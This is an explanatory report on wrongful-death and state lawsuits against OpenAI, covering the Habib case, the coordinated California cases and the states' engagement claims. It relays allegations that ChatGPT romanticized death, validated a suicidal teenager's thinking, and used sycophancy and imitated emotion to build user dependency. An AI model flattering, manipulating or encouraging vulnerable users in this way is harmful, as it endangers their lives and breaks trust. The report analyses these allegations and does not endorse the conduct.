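Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a more recent case, the suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. According to the suit, after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas without prompting and romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. He began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March.

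OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, so it was probably not the model in those last conversations. If the allegations are accurate, a newer model that scored much better on OpenAI's safety tests still validated a suicidal teenager's thinking. The claim that ChatGPT raised these ideas first is also directly relevant to whether the user steered the chatbot, and it could be checked against the logs. But a chatbot can raise bleak ideas because they are relevant to a philosophical subject, so this wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI had rewarded engagement.

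### The coordinated California cases

The Raine suit has not gone to trial. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy, despite the Raines' opposition, granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The proceeding is called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the court found that the cases shared questions of law and fact.

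By December 1, 2026, the number of cases had grown to 33, and they are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. According to Focal News, a central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective design even without proof that it was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that law. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice, and therefore a defect.

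No court appears to have ruled yet on whether GPT-4o's design was defective or whether a user's misuse excuses OpenAI. The closest decision came in a federal case about a killing followed by a suicide. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case while the state cases went ahead, partly because the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others. His decision was about where and when the claims could proceed and did not address whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

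A verdict for the Raines might also leave open whether training on user approval shaped the chatbot's replies. A jury could find the design defective because OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages and never ended a conversation. A verdict for OpenAI could likewise rest on the distinction between products and services. Researchers may learn more from the evidence lawyers obtain than from the verdict, if the court makes that evidence public.

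### What the states allege about engagement

State governments are making a broader claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states' examples include ChatGPT promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide.

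The eight states also cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to raise engagement and build dependency. This theory is close to the Raines' but applies to the public as a whole. Bernard and Hendrix point out that it also resembles the claims states brought against social media companies. That comparison is useful but limited, because a social media feed chooses among posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot writes the reply itself. Engagement training can therefore change the content as well as the selection.

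The states coordinated their eight suits, share lawyers and use large identical passages, so the suits are not independent investigations. Their main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety, so they may win without proving why its models flattered people. To support their claim about engagement, the states would need internal records of what OpenAI rewarded in training and how it chose between model versions. The Raines would need the same kind of records for the versions their son used.
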